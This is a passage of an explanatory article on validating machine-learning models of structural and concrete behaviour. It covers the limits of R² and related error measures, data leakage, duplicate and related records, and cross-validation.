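# Validating machine-learning models in structural engineering: why R² and similar fit statistics are not enough

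## The models, their data and what validation has to establish

Structural engineers use machine-learning models to predict how a beam, wall, column or concrete mix will behave from its properties. A typical model predicts the load at which a beam will fail from its width, depth, reinforcement and concrete strength. Validating the model means finding out whether an engineer can rely on that prediction for a beam that nobody has loaded to failure. Most published models come with an R², or coefficient of determination, which is 1 when predictions match measurements exactly and 0 when they are no more accurate than using the average measurement for every prediction. A high R² is evidence that the model fits one set of measurements well, but whether it is evidence of anything more depends on where those measurements came from and how the researchers obtained the score.

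### What the models predict, and the equations they would replace

Shear strength, the force at which a beam fails along a diagonal crack, is the most studied quantity for beams. In *Shear strength prediction of reinforced concrete beams using machine learning*, Sandeep, Tiprak and colleagues (2022) call this the most critical failure because it is brittle and can bring a structure down suddenly. For walls in earthquake zones, the usual target is drift capacity, which is how far the top of the wall can move sideways, relative to its height, before the wall has lost 20% of its peak strength. For concrete itself, the usual target is compressive strength, the stress at which a sample crushes, in megapascals (MPa).

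Design codes already contain equations for many such quantities. Some follow from mechanics. For example, the bending strength of an ordinary beam comes fairly directly from the balance of forces between steel and concrete. Shear strength is harder to derive, because once a diagonal crack has opened, the way force crosses it depends on many properties. Codes therefore use empirical equations, which researchers fit to experiments. STRUCTURE magazine's *Hope, Hype, or Hindrance for Structural Engineering* notes that many relations in ACI 318, the American concrete code, are pure regression fits or engineering formulas with fitted constants.

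For decades the ACI equation for the shear force that the concrete carries in a beam was

V = 2 √f′c · b · d

where f′c is the specified compressive strength in pounds per square inch, b the width and d the depth to the steel, both in inches. An engineer can work it out by hand. It also makes strength grow in strict proportion to depth, whereas in experiments the average shear stress at failure falls as beams get deeper. ACI 318 took account of this "size effect" only in 2019. The equation is low on purpose, too. According to Xu, Dönmez and colleagues (2023), in *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test*, the code writers set it at the lower edge of the experimental data, about 65% below the best average fit. Xu and colleagues estimate that, even with the 2019 change, the load that breaks a beam in shear is anywhere from 1.7 to 8 times the design load.

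The equation for wall drift is a more recent case. Abdullah and Wallace fitted it by linear regression to 164 wall experiments, and ACI 318-19 includes a version of it:

drift capacity (%) = 3.85 − λ/α − v/(10 √f′c)

Here λ describes how slender the compressed edge of the wall is, α depends on the layout of the steel hoops there, and v is the peak shear stress. STRUCTURE magazine reports that XGBoost, a machine-learning algorithm given the same 164 walls and inputs, put 76% of its predictions within 10% of the measured drift, compared with about 53% for the linear regression. A closer fit to the same data is the usual argument for machine learning in this field. But the published comparison includes no separate score for walls kept out of the fitting, so it is weak evidence of how well either model would predict the drift of a new wall.

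### The algorithms

Researchers mostly choose from a short list of algorithms, often trying several and keeping the one with the best score. *Beyond development* (Zaker Esteghamati, Bean and colleagues, 2024) describes current practice as heavily focused on finding the most "accurate" model.

*Linear regression* multiplies each input by a constant and adds up the results. A *random forest* averages many decision trees, each of which is trained on a different random sample of the data and sorts records by yes-or-no questions (is the beam deeper than 400 mm?). *Gradient boosting* also uses trees but adds them one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones; XGBoost is a popular version. Outside the range of the data, ordinary tree models predict constant values, regardless of the mechanics. A *support vector machine*, in its regression form, fits the flattest function that keeps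 most records within a chosen tolerance. A *neural network* passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. *Genetic programming* starts with random equations, then recombines and mutates the better ones. The result is an equation that an engineer can write down, unlike a forest of several hundred trees.

### Training sets, test sets and overfitting

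During training, the algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions come close to known results. The records it uses for this are called the training set.

Suppose we plot the shear strength of ten beams against their depth. The points rise from left to right, but they scatter because concrete and laboratories vary. A smooth curve through the middle misses nearly all of them by a little. A more flexible curve can pass through all ten, which gives it an R² of 1 on those beams. Then a laboratory tests an eleventh beam to failure, with a depth between those of the fourth and fifth. The smooth curve misses the new point by about as much as before, but the flexible curve may miss it badly because it rises sharply there to reach one stray point. This is overfitting, in which a model fits accidental features of its training data and so makes larger errors on new data. Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues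 list small, unrepresentative data sets and models too complex for their data among the causes, and both are common in structural engineering.

As a standard precaution, researchers fit the model to only some of the records, the training set, and compute its score on the rest, the test set. *An Extended Multi-Model Regression Approach for Compressive Strength Prediction* (2021) uses a typical split of 1,030 concrete records, with a random 70% (721) for training and the other 309 for testing. A split like this reveals when a flexible model has overfitted the training set. Whether it reveals other faults depends on how much the test records differ from the training records.

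### Experiments and simulations

The data are usually of two kinds, physical experiments and computer simulations.

One laboratory rarely breaks enough specimens to train a model, so researchers combine results from decades of papers, but the resulting data sets are still small. *Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Energy Behavior of RC Shear Walls* (2021) uses 312 wall experiments and mentions other collections of 265, 393 and 521. *Database of shear experiments on steel fiber reinforced concrete beams without stirrups* contains 488 experiments. Data sets for concrete mixes are also small, even though mixes are far cheaper to make than walls. In *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 556 studies that trained models on laboratory data and found that most had fewer than 500 records. Besides cost,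 *BridgeNet* (2025) attributes the shortage to engineering firms' reluctance to share their design data and to academics, who tend to build a data set for one application and do not always release it.

Uneven coverage is probably a bigger problem than the size of the datasets, because most experiments are done on specimens that are cheap to test. Yu, Le and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Main Models for Size Effect on Shear Strength*, examined a database of 784 shear experiments on beams without stirrups (the steel hoops that resist shear). In 87% of them the beam was less than 508 mm deep, and in 97% less than 1.27 m. That leaves about two dozen deeper beams, while the outrigger beams of tall buildings reach about 6 m. Other properties also vary with depth. From the smallest beams to the largest, the average proportion of steel falls by a factor of about ten, because laboratories happened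 to choose lighter reinforcement for their large specimens. When the deep beams fail at a low stress, a model can't easily separate the effect of depth from that of steel using the data alone. Empirical code equations are based on data that are no better. Reineck, Kuchma and colleagues, in *Shear database for reinforced concrete members without shear reinforcement*, observe that code provisions usually rest on a limited and somewhat arbitrary subset of the thousands of experiments available.

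The records also come in clusters. Specimens from one paper tend to share a cement, an aggregate, a loading machine and a crew, and a single mix often appears several times at different ages. Li and colleagues used language models to extract 8,979 records from 278 publications, by far the largest open collection for concretes that blend cement with other binders. Those records cover 3,121 distinct mixes, or roughly three records per mix. Industrial data can be much more repetitive. *Comparative Assessment of Concrete Compressive Strength Prediction at Industry Scale* (2026) uses about 70,000 strength records from one American infrastructure project, which cover only 142 mixes.

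Simulations avoid the cost of laboratory tests. A finite-element program divides a member into small pieces and calculates how they deform and fail together. A model trained on its output, known as a surrogate model, gives nearly instant answers where the program might need hours. Researchers usually choose the inputs on a grid, so the number of rows can overstate how varied the data are. One set that Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues re-examined has 3,512 simulations of thin steel channels with slotted webs. The two inputs that matter most for strength, the thickness of the steel and the length of the slots, occur in only nine combinations. Each combination has about 390 rows on average, so almost every row in a random test set will have near neighbours in the training set. A surrogate also reproduces errors in the finite-element simulations.

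### The standard example: 1,030 concretes

One public data set is used throughout this literature. I-Cheng Yeh compiled it for a 1998 paper on predicting the strength of high-performance concrete with a neural network, and released it in 2007. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Concrete Compressive Strength* (2007) lists 1,030 records with no missing values. Seven of the eight inputs are quantities in kilograms per cubic metre of concrete: cement, blast-furnace slag, fly ash, water, superplasticizer (an additive that makes the mix flow with less water), coarse aggregate and fine aggregate. The eighth is age, from 1 to 365 days. The output is compressive strength in MPa.

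It is still the most widely used open data set in the field. *Partial Inverse Design of High-Performance Concrete Using Cooperative Neural Networks* (2025) calls it a reliable benchmark and uses the 749 records with ages up to 28 days. A shared benchmark makes algorithms easier to compare, but this one covers only a narrow range of the world's concrete. Li and colleagues point out that the records come from only 17 publications and that slag and fly ash are the only cement substitutes in them. The eight inputs leave out cement chemistry, curing temperature and specimen size. The file also doesn't list the publication each record came from, so researchers cannot readily keep one laboratory's results together when dividing the data.

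### Reported accuracy and the questions it leaves open

The scores in published work are high. Aziz, Osabel and colleagues (2025), in *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Structural Engineering*, reviewed 100 studies, mainly from 2020 to 2024, and found that R² was the main yardstick, typically with one or two error measures beside it. They give accuracy scores above 0.80 for the common algorithms and an average of 0.90 for optimized and hybrid ones. These are the original authors' own figures, and the word "accuracy" in the review sometimes means R² and sometimes the share of correct classifications. A few of the R² values show the range:

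| Predicted quantity | Data | Algorithm | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete columns wrapped in fibre-reinforced polymer | 465 samples | Neural network | 0.83 |
| Shear strength of beams with stirrups | 466 experiments | Genetic programming | 0.89 |
| Buckling load of Y-section steel columns | 57 experiments | Neural network with an optimizer | 0.929 |
| Depth of wear of concrete | 216 records | Bagged ensemble | 0.999 |
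| Load capacity of cellular steel beams | 14,094 simulations | Gradient boosting | 0.999 |

Larger datasets do not reliably give higher scores; the 57 steel columns gave a higher one than the 465 wrapped columns. Models fitted to simulations have an advantage because the same inputs always return the same answer, whereas experimental results vary. Xu and colleagues selected 25 beams broadly similar to one very large specimen. Even after adjustment for section size and concrete strength, the beams' shear strengths had a standard deviation of 22.4% of the mean. Some of that may reflect differences in depth, but much of it is scatter that no model could predict from the usual inputs. An R² of 0.999 on laboratory data is therefore a reason to examine the model more closely. Yet Aziz and colleagues note that only a small proportion of published machine-learning models are ever tested on wholly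 independent data.

A good fit statistic leaves three questions open, and validation is the work of answering them.

Validation has to establish whether the model predicts new specimens accurately. The beam an engineer wants to build may be deeper than nearly every beam in the database, or contain a cement that none of the source laboratories used. A random test set contains few or no such cases.

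Validation has to establish whether a model follows mechanics. Machine-learning models capture association, not causation, as Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues stress. In the shear database, deeper beams tend to have lighter reinforcement, so a model can attribute the effect of one to the other with almost no loss in R². The error appears when someone uses the model to design a deep beam with heavy reinforcement.

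Validation also has to establish whether a model tends to overestimate or underestimate strength. The old ACI shear equation fits the data poorly, but it lies at their lower edge, so most of its errors are on the safe side. A model fitted by minimizing squared error runs through the middle of the data, so it will overestimate the strength of roughly half the specimens. R² does not reflect this difference because it squares each error, so a beam that fails 50 kilonewtons below its prediction lowers R² as much as one that fails 50 kilonewtons above.

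## Reading R² and other error measures

All the common fit statistics are calculated from the measured value for each specimen and the model's prediction for it. Suppose five beams failed at 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 kN, and a model predicts 20% too much for each of them, so 120, 240, 360, 480 and 600 kN. Every prediction is unsafe, because each beam fails before it reaches the predicted load. Yet the correlation coefficient between the measured and predicted loads, a widely reported statistic, is 1, the highest possible value.

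In the formulas below, y is a specimen's measured strength and p is its predicted strength. Their averages over all n specimens are ȳ and p̄, and Σ is the sum over the same specimens.

### R² and r²

The coefficient of determination compares the model's squared errors with those from predicting the average every time:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − p)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

For the five beams, the errors are 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 kN, and their squares add up to 22,000. Predicting the average, 300 kN, for every beam would give a sum of 100,000. R² is therefore 1 − 22,000/100,000, or 0.78. A model with a larger sum of squared errors than predicting the average has a negative R², and there is no lower limit.

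The squared correlation, r², is the square of

r = Σ(y − ȳ)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(y − ȳ)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

The squared correlation, r², measures how closely the points lie to a straight line of any nonzero slope when we plot predictions against measurements. Our five points lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1.2, so r² is 1, although correct predictions would lie on a line with a slope of 1. In effect, r² is the R² the model would have after the best possible straight-line correction to its predictions (here, dividing each by 1.2). That makes r² at least as high as R² on the same data, so a paper that reports r² as R² can make its model look more accurate, but never less.

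r² and R² are easy to confuse because they are equal for an ordinary linear regression scored on its own training data. They generally differ for a neural network or a random forest, and for any model scored on a test set. In *Investigation of Performance Metrics in Regression Analysis and Machine Learning-Based Prediction Models*, Plevris, Solorzano and colleagues (2022) give an example with ten pairs of values, where r² is 0.927 and R² is 0.900. They then change one prediction from 297 to 40, where the true value is 300. The r² drops to 0.335, which could still be read as a weak relationship, while R² drops to −0.05, which is worse than predicting the average. They also cite a count of eight different formulas for R² in the literature and advise researchers always to state which one they used.

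In a simulation, Plevris and colleagues gave each prediction a random error of up to 100% in either direction. The correlation r still averaged 0.59, but the "variance accounted for" was −0.84. This measure is identical to R² when the errors average zero, according to the scikit-learn documentation for *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*. When they instead multiplied all the predictions by the same factor, as in our five beams, r stayed at 1 whatever the factor.

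### Adjusted R²

Some papers also report an adjusted R², which takes account of the number of inputs, k:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

Adjusted R² corrects for the number of inputs, because adding an input to a linear regression never lowers its R² on the training data, even if the input is irrelevant, such as the day of the week the beam was cast. If a model fitted to five beams has an R² of 0.78, its adjusted R² is 0.71 with one input and 0.12 with three. The correction hardly matters on data sets of the usual size. With 1,030 concretes and eight inputs, it lowers an R² of 0.900 to 0.899.

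Adjusted R² also corrects only for the number of inputs. A neural network with eight inputs may have hundreds of adjustable weights, yet it gets the same correction as a linear regression with nine constants. Adjusted R² therefore gives little protection against overfitting in the models this field uses. Scoring the model on a test set addresses overfitting much more directly.

### RMSE, MAE and percentage error

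The remaining common measures describe the typical size of an error:

RMSE = √[Σ(y − p)² / n]

MAE = Σ|y − p| / n

MAPE = (100% / n) × Σ(|y − p| / y)

The root mean square error (RMSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE) are in the units of the prediction, here kilonewtons. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the measured value. The five beams have an RMSE of 66 kN, an MAE of 60 kN and a MAPE of 20%. The names vary between papers, so it is safer to check the formula than the label. Plevris and colleagues call MAE the "mean absolute gross error", and *A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models* (2025) calls it the "mean average error".

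The choice between these measures affects which model looks best. If two nominally identical beams fail at 240 and 360 kN, the model must give one prediction for both, because their inputs are the same. RMSE is lowest for a prediction of 300 kN, while MAE is the same for any prediction from 240 to 360. MAPE is lowest at 240, because an error of 120 kN is 33% of the stronger beam's strength but 50% of the weaker one's. Researchers who select models by MAPE will therefore tend to get lower predictions. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021) list this bias among MAPE's drawbacks in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*. Low predictions err on the safe side for strength, but not for a quantity like deflection.

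The table compares four models of the original five beams. Their MAE is the same.

| Predictions | r² | R² | RMSE (kN) | MAE (kN) | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% too high for every beam | 1 | 0.78 | 66 | 60 | 20% |
| 20% too low for every beam | 1 | 0.78 | 66 | 60 | 20% |
| 60 kN too high for every beam | 1 | 0.82 | 60 | 60 | 27% |
| Exact for four beams, 300 kN too high for the strongest | 0.88 | 0.10 | 134 | 60 | 12% |

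R² and RMSE rank the model that is 60 kN too high everywhere as the best of the four, and the one with a single huge error as by far the worst. MAPE reverses the order, ranking the model with the huge error first. Neither ranking is wrong. Squaring makes one error of 300 kN count as much as 25 errors of 60 kN, which is reasonable if a single large error could cause a building to collapse, but unreasonable if the outlier comes from a typing mistake in the database.

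The two models that are 20% out have identical scores in every column, although only one of them is unsafe.

### Why R² depends on the range of the data

RMSE and R² are two ways of writing the same information, linked by the spread of the measured values:

R² = 1 − (RMSE / s)²

where s is the standard deviation of the measured strengths (dividing by n). The five beams have an s of 141 kN. If a model has an RMSE of 20 kN on them, its R² is 0.98. Now take five beams with strengths of 280, 290, 300, 310 and 320 kN, and a model with the same RMSE of 20 kN. Here s is only 14 kN, and R² is minus 1. The errors are just as large in kilonewtons, and a designer might well be satisfied with them, but R² has gone from nearly perfect to worse than useless.

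R² can also rise just as quickly. If we add one beam that failed at 1,000 kN to the narrow group, and the RMSE over all six is still 20 kN, R² rises from minus 1 to 0.994. The predictions for the beams near 300 kN are no better, but the large specimen has increased the spread in failure loads, so the errors are now small relative to that spread.

In shear databases, large beams carry far more load than small ones, so a model of failure load can reach a high R² mainly by predicting higher loads for larger beams. If we divide the measured and predicted loads by width and depth to compare stresses, the R² may be much lower, even though the model is the same. A paper's R² therefore depends partly on whether its model predicts a force or a stress.

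Scatter in the experiments also limits the R² a model can reach. *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise* (2019), written with biological data in mind, derives upper limits for R² from the noise in the measured values alone, whatever inputs the model uses. The same reasoning applies to beams. If repeated experiments on the same beam vary with a standard deviation of 10 kN, even a perfect model cannot have an RMSE much below 10 kN on new results. That caps R² at about 0.995 for the beams between 100 and 500 kN and at about 0.5 for those between 280 and 320 kN.

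R² values from different data sets are therefore not directly comparable. In the review by Aziz and colleagues, R² is 0.83 for wrapped concrete columns and 0.999 for simulated steel beams. The higher value could come from better modelling, a wider range of strengths or the lack of experimental scatter, and R² alone cannot distinguish between these. The user guide of scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, also warns in *Metrics and scoring* that R² "may not be meaningfully comparable across different datasets" because the variance depends on the data set. Comparing two models on the same test specimens is fine, since s is then the same for both. To interpret a single R², a reader needs at least the standard deviation of the measured values, and preferably their range.

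### Fits that differ only in the plot

In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four data sets of eleven points each to show what summary statistics can hide. In all four, the average of x is 9, the average of y is 7.50, the best-fitting line is y = 3.00 + 0.500x, and the correlation is 0.816, which gives an R² of 0.67. The RMSE around the line is also the same, about 1.12.

The four plots look very different. In the first, the points are scattered around a rising line. In the second, they follow a smooth curve that a straight line doesn't fit. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a line and one lies far above it, pulling the fitted line upwards. In the fourth, ten points share the same x, and a single distant point determines the slope.

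All of these patterns have counterparts in structural data. The curve corresponds to fitting a straight line to shear stresses that fall nonlinearly with depth. The stray point could be a specimen recorded with a misplaced decimal point. The distant point resembles a database in which nearly all the beams are shallow and one or two very deep ones determine the trend with size.

MAE varies a little across the quartet, from about 0.72 for the set with the stray point to 0.97 for the curved one. Judged by MAE alone, the set with the stray point fits best, and you would need a plot to see why. Unidata, a US centre for earth-science data, warns that R² is sensitive to outliers and recommends reporting MAE as well, but adds that plotting the data is always necessary.

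For a machine-learning model with many inputs, researchers usually plot predicted against measured values and draw the line of perfect agreement. The 20% overestimate for our five beams is obvious on such a plot. A curve like Anscombe's can still be hard to see, because specimens with very different depths may have similar strengths and so appear close together. Plotting the errors against each input, starting with depth, is more likely to reveal the curve.

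### Using the bounds on RMSE to check published results

RMSE can never be smaller than MAE. For n specimens,

MAE ≤ RMSE ≤ √n × MAE

The lower bound holds because RMSE² minus MAE² is the variance of the absolute errors, which cannot be negative. RMSE and MAE are equal only if all the errors have the same size, as for the model that was 60 kN too high for every beam. RMSE reaches the upper bound when one specimen accounts for the entire error, as for the model with a single miss of 300 kN, whose RMSE of 134 kN is √5 times its MAE. If the errors add up to zero, as they do for a least-squares fit with a constant term, the upper bound tightens to √(n/2) × MAE, because errors in the other direction must then balance any large error.

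The ratio of RMSE to MAE roughly indicates how much the errors vary in size. It is about 1.25 for normally distributed errors. A much higher ratio means that a few specimens account for much of the squared error, and those specimens are worth identifying.

RMSE cannot be smaller than MAE for the same predictions, so a ratio of RMSE to MAE below one means there is a mistake. Chen and Nguyen (2026), in *When Error Metrics Contradict*, applied this test to a 2025 paper by Truong and Chou in *Artificial Intelligence Review*, which presents an elaborate optimized ensemble for civil engineering problems. The published RMSE is smaller than the MAE on all five of its data sets. For the elastic modulus of recycled-aggregate concrete, the paper gives an MAE of 1.2589 and an RMSE of 0.1531. The corresponding figures are 57.99 and 6.95 for the load capacity of piles, and 3.72 and 1.43 for the long-term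 deflection of concrete beams. The values labelled RMSE therefore are not root mean square errors. Chen and Nguyen report the same pattern in four earlier papers that share at least one author with the 2025 paper, including one on the punching shear strength of flat slabs.

They also trained an ordinary random forest and an XGBoost model on three of the data sets, using the same train-test proportions. The forest had a lower MAE than the published ensemble for the concrete (0.93 against 1.26) and the beam deflections (2.78 against 3.72), and a slightly higher MAE for the piles (61.1 against 58.0). The comparison can only use MAE and MAPE because the published RMSE values are unusable.

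The test is attractive because a reader needs only the two numbers in the paper, not the data or code. Where a paper gives s, the standard deviation of the test values, a reader can do a similar check using the link between R², RMSE and s. Both checks catch only impossible combinations, so wrong values that stay within the bounds will pass.

### The case for R²

Researchers disagree about whether to use R² at all. Plevris and colleagues quote Spiess and Neumeyer, who consider R² inappropriate for showing that a nonlinear model is valid and would ideally remove it from the literature on fitting such models. Chicco and colleagues instead propose R² as the standard measure for regression in every scientific field.

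They argue mainly that R² is easier to interpret. An error of 0.7 could mean an excellent model or a very poor one, depending on the scale of the predicted quantity, while R² has a fixed best value of 1 and a meaningful zero. For this reason they set aside RMSE, MAE and MAPE, and compare R² in detail only with the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE). SMAPE divides each error by the average of the measured and predicted values, and ranges from 0 to 200%.

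They construct five cases in which SMAPE does badly. In one, the true values are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the predictions are exact except for ten zeros. R² is 0.995 if the zeros replace the ten smallest values and −0.10 if they replace the ten largest, but SMAPE is 20% either way. In another case, a polynomial overfits the data, passing exactly through the first ten of twenty points and then diverging sharply from the rest. When the eleventh point is included, R² falls from 1 to −215, while SMAPE rises only to 18%. In a third, the true values are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and a model that predicts 1 every time has an R² of −0.35 but a SMAPE of only 24%.

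These are good reasons to prefer R² to SMAPE, but much weaker reasons to prefer it to RMSE. Chicco and colleagues show that R² and RMSE always rank models in the same order on any one data set, so RMSE would have revealed the same failures.

The same link weakens their evidence from real data. They trained three kinds of model to predict the stage of liver disease from the health records of 615 people, then ranked the models by six measures. R², RMSE and the mean square error gave one order, MAE gave a second, and MAPE and SMAPE gave a third. The first three had to agree, because the mean square error is RMSE squared and R² follows from either. Their agreement, which the paper takes as a sign that R² is the most informative measure, therefore carries no more weight than a ranking from one measure.

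Converting kilonewtons to pounds leaves R² unchanged, but R² depends strongly on the range of the true values, as the beams between 280 and 320 kN show. Chicco and colleagues also write that an R² of 0.8 clearly indicates a very good model regardless of that range, yet they note in passing that data with a good overall R² can split into groups that each have a low one. A positive R² also does not resemble a percentage of correct answers, although they suggest it does. Our first model has an R² of 0.78 and gets none of the five beams right.

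R² does have an advantage over the error measures, and the narrow group of beams shows it best. The model's RMSE of 20 kN is only about 7% of the roughly 300 kN typical of these beams, but its R² of minus 1 shows that predicting 300 kN for every beam would have been more accurate, with an RMSE of 14 kN. The model has therefore learned nothing useful about how these beams differ. A paper should report both measures, because RMSE gives the size of the error and R² shows whether the model is more accurate than predicting the average for every beam. Chicco and colleagues' argument is about which single statistic is the most informative, and it could be entirely correct even if that statistic is not enough to validate a model.

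### Why more measures add little evidence

R² has many alternatives. Naser and Alavi (2021), in *Error Metrics and Performance Fitness Indicators for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, examine 78 measures for regression and classification, with an emphasis on engineering. They argue that what makes a good model depends on various factors, and that choosing proper measures is a necessary part of assessing one. The chapter *Goodness of Fit* in TU Delft's civil engineering textbook similarly teaches students that such measures are not a ground truth, that they can lead to different results, and that the engineer has to weigh them.

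Plevris and colleagues also tested ten unitless measures on deliberately bad predictions. They drew 100 "true" values and 100 "predictions" at random between 10 and 100, and repeated this 1,000 times. Two measures, the normalized mean bias and the fractional bias, were often close to zero, their ideal value. The researchers count this as poor performance. That seems a little harsh, because a bias measure is only meant to detect whether predictions are too high or too low on average, and random guesses from the right range are neither. For the five beams, the average error of +60 kN is the one simple statistic that shows the direction of the problem. Still, the simulation shows why a bias measure shouldn't be used as a score for accuracy.

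Reporting eight error measures instead of two usually doesn't make a model's validation more thorough, because changing the formula for the error adds no new information about the beams. *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (Botchkarev, 2018) sorts measures of this kind into types, and according to Plevris and colleagues, three choices determine the structure of the basic ones: how to measure the distance between a prediction and the true value, how to normalize it, and how to combine the distances over the data set. MAPE, for instance, takes absolute differences, divides them by the measured values and averages the result.

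A second measure can be useful if it treats the errors differently. Comparing MAE with RMSE indicates how much the errors vary in size, and the mean signed error shows whether the model tends to overpredict or underpredict. Beyond a handful, additional measures mostly repeat the same information. All of them are also calculated from the same pairs of measured and predicted values, so a flaw in how those pairs were obtained affects every measure. If the test beams are near copies of beams in the training set, R² will be too high and RMSE, MAE and MAPE will be too low, and calculating more measures from the same predictions would not reveal the problem.

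## Setting aside test data and cross-validating

A test score is evidence of how a model will perform on new beams only if the researchers built the model without using any information from the test beams. This is hard to ensure, because a test measurement can influence the model through a duplicate record, a scaling constant, or the researchers' choice of which model to publish. These are all forms of leakage, which is the use of information during development that would not be available when the model is applied. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that had listed 648 affected papers in 30 scientific fields by mid-2024.

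Researchers can avoid most leakage by working in a fixed order:

1. Remove duplicate records.
2. Identify related records, such as one concrete mix measured at several ages, and label each group.
3. Split the data into a training set and a test set, keeping each group on one side if the model is meant for new groups.
4. Work out all preprocessing, including scaling constants and the choice of inputs, from the training set alone.
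5. Choose the algorithm and its settings by cross-validation within the training set.
6. Train the chosen model on the whole training set and score it on the test set once.

### Duplicates and related records

Exact copies are easy to find by computer. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a well-known archive of time series, converts each record into a hash, a code that is the same for identical records, and counts the test records that also appear in the training set. It also looks for identical records with different labels. In concrete data, these would be records with the same mix and age but different strengths. They are probably repeat experiments and worth keeping, as long as they are all on the same side of the split. If the strengths match too, the records are more likely to be one result entered twice.

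The standard set of 1,030 concretes appears to contain about 25 exact copies. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026) uses 1,005 distinct concrete records, the number that would remain after removing 25 copies. The original paper is little help in cleaning the file because, according to AppliedPredictiveModeling's *Compressive Strength of Concrete from Yeh (1998)*, Yeh analysed only 727 of roughly 1,000 samples and it is unclear which ones he excluded. Other collections have many more copies. In *A Large Open Multi-Energy Corpus of Soil Compaction Tests, with Machine-Learning Baselines* (2026), a random split leaves 40% of the test records with an exact copy in the training data.

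Related records are a bigger problem for the 1,030 concretes, because the same mix appears at several ages. To group these records, researchers need a rule for what counts as one mix. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), on cement-free binders made from slag, identifies distinct mixes within each source study by their proportions and slag properties, and ignores curing age, curing conditions and specimen shape. In the copy of the 1,030 concretes included with tidymodels, a family of statistics packages, the third and fourth rows have the same amounts of cement, slag, fly ash, water and superplasticizer.

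*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports that 181 mixes in the file have strengths at two or more ages. The total number of distinct mixes is probably a little over 400, since the software company Neural Designer finds 416 in a file of 28-day strengths that seems to come from the same data. If 416 is right, about 235 mixes have a strength at only one age, and the other 181 supply about three-quarters of the records, at roughly four each.

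A random split will nearly always separate such records. Take the 70/30 split in *An Extended Multi-Model Regression Approach for Compressive Strength Prediction and Optimization*. If a mix has k records and one of them is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the others is in the training set is about

1 − 0.3^(k − 1)

If 30% of the records are randomly set aside for testing, the chance that a test record's concrete mix also appears in the training data is 70% for a mix with two records and 97% for a mix with four. A flexible model can then recognise the mix from its exact quantities and estimate the missing strength from those measured at other ages. The test score therefore measures how well the model predicts strength at another age for a mix it has already seen. An engineer designing a new mix has no measured strengths at any age, so the score is likely to overstate the model's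 accuracy for that purpose.

The remedy is to hold out whole mixes. *BOxCrete* (2026), which presents an open-source model of concrete strength, holds out 12 complete mixes and predicts their strength from 1 to 28 days. It repeats this with five different test sets, so the result depends less on which mixes are in the test set.

Data can also be grouped by things other than mix. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* also checks whether the same subject, device or recording session appears on both sides of a split, and labels each data set as leaking, clean or unknown. Beams from one laboratory are related in a similar way, and a stricter form of grouping leaves out one published study at a time. Under those labels, the 1,030 concretes would be unknown, because their sources aren't listed in the file.

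### Preprocessing after the split

Many algorithms work better when all inputs are on a similar scale. A common method is to subtract each input's average and divide by its standard deviation. If one test beam is 3 m deep and the rest of the database is shallow, including that beam changes both constants, so the scaled training data depend partly on the test set. For the concrete data, *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* uses 659 records for training, another 165 to decide which version of the network to keep, and 206 for the test set. It avoids the problem by calculating the scaling constants from the 659 training records alone. The same rule applies to filling in missing values and removing outliers.

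Choosing the inputs is riskier, because it usually involves the measured response. Suppose a researcher has 60 wall experiments and 40 candidate inputs, and keeps the five inputs that correlate best with drift across all 60 walls. With so many candidates, some will correlate by chance, and the correlations were calculated using the test walls too. The model will then predict those walls better than it would predict new ones. To avoid this, the researcher has to repeat the selection within each training set, even if the chosen inputs differ from one set to the next.

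### k-fold cross-validation

A single test set can be very small. A 30% share of the 164 wall experiments behind the ACI drift equation is 49 walls, and a few odd specimens could noticeably change the score. Cross-validation uses every record for testing in turn. With five folds, it works like this:

1. Divide the records into five folds of similar size, keeping related records together where necessary.
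2. Set the first fold aside. Fit the preprocessing and the model to the other four, then predict the first.
3. Do the same for each of the other folds, starting from scratch every time.
4. Compare the predictions with the measurements.

Every specimen now has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. Calculating R² from all of these predictions together is usually better than averaging five separate values, because R² depends on the range of strengths, which may be narrow in a small fold. The researcher then discards the five models and trains the final model on all the available records.

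The fold scores also give some idea of the uncertainty, but researchers often overstate their precision. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations of the five scores, divided by √5, on either side of their mean. Roth compared such intervals with scores on large amounts of held-out data and found that they contained the held-out score only 55% of the time, compared with about 87% without the division by √5. The folds share most of their training data, so their scores are not independent.

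Repeating cross-validation with new random folds makes the result depend less on one division of the data. It doesn't help if records from the same source are split between folds. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. For a model meant for new patients, that is a sample of 30, however often the segments are reshuffled. Likewise, a hundred strength measurements from ten mixes are a sample of ten if the model is meant for new mixes.

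### Nested cross-validation

Most algorithms have settings that the researcher must choose before training, such as the number of trees in a random forest or layers in a neural network. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings and publishes the lowest cross-validation error. That error is probably too low, because the researcher used the same data to choose the setting and to judge it, and the winning setting was partly lucky with these particular folds.

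Nested cross-validation separates the two jobs by running one cross-validation inside another. With five outer and five inner folds:

1. Set aside the first outer fold.
2. Divide the remaining records into five inner folds, and use them to compare all 20 settings.
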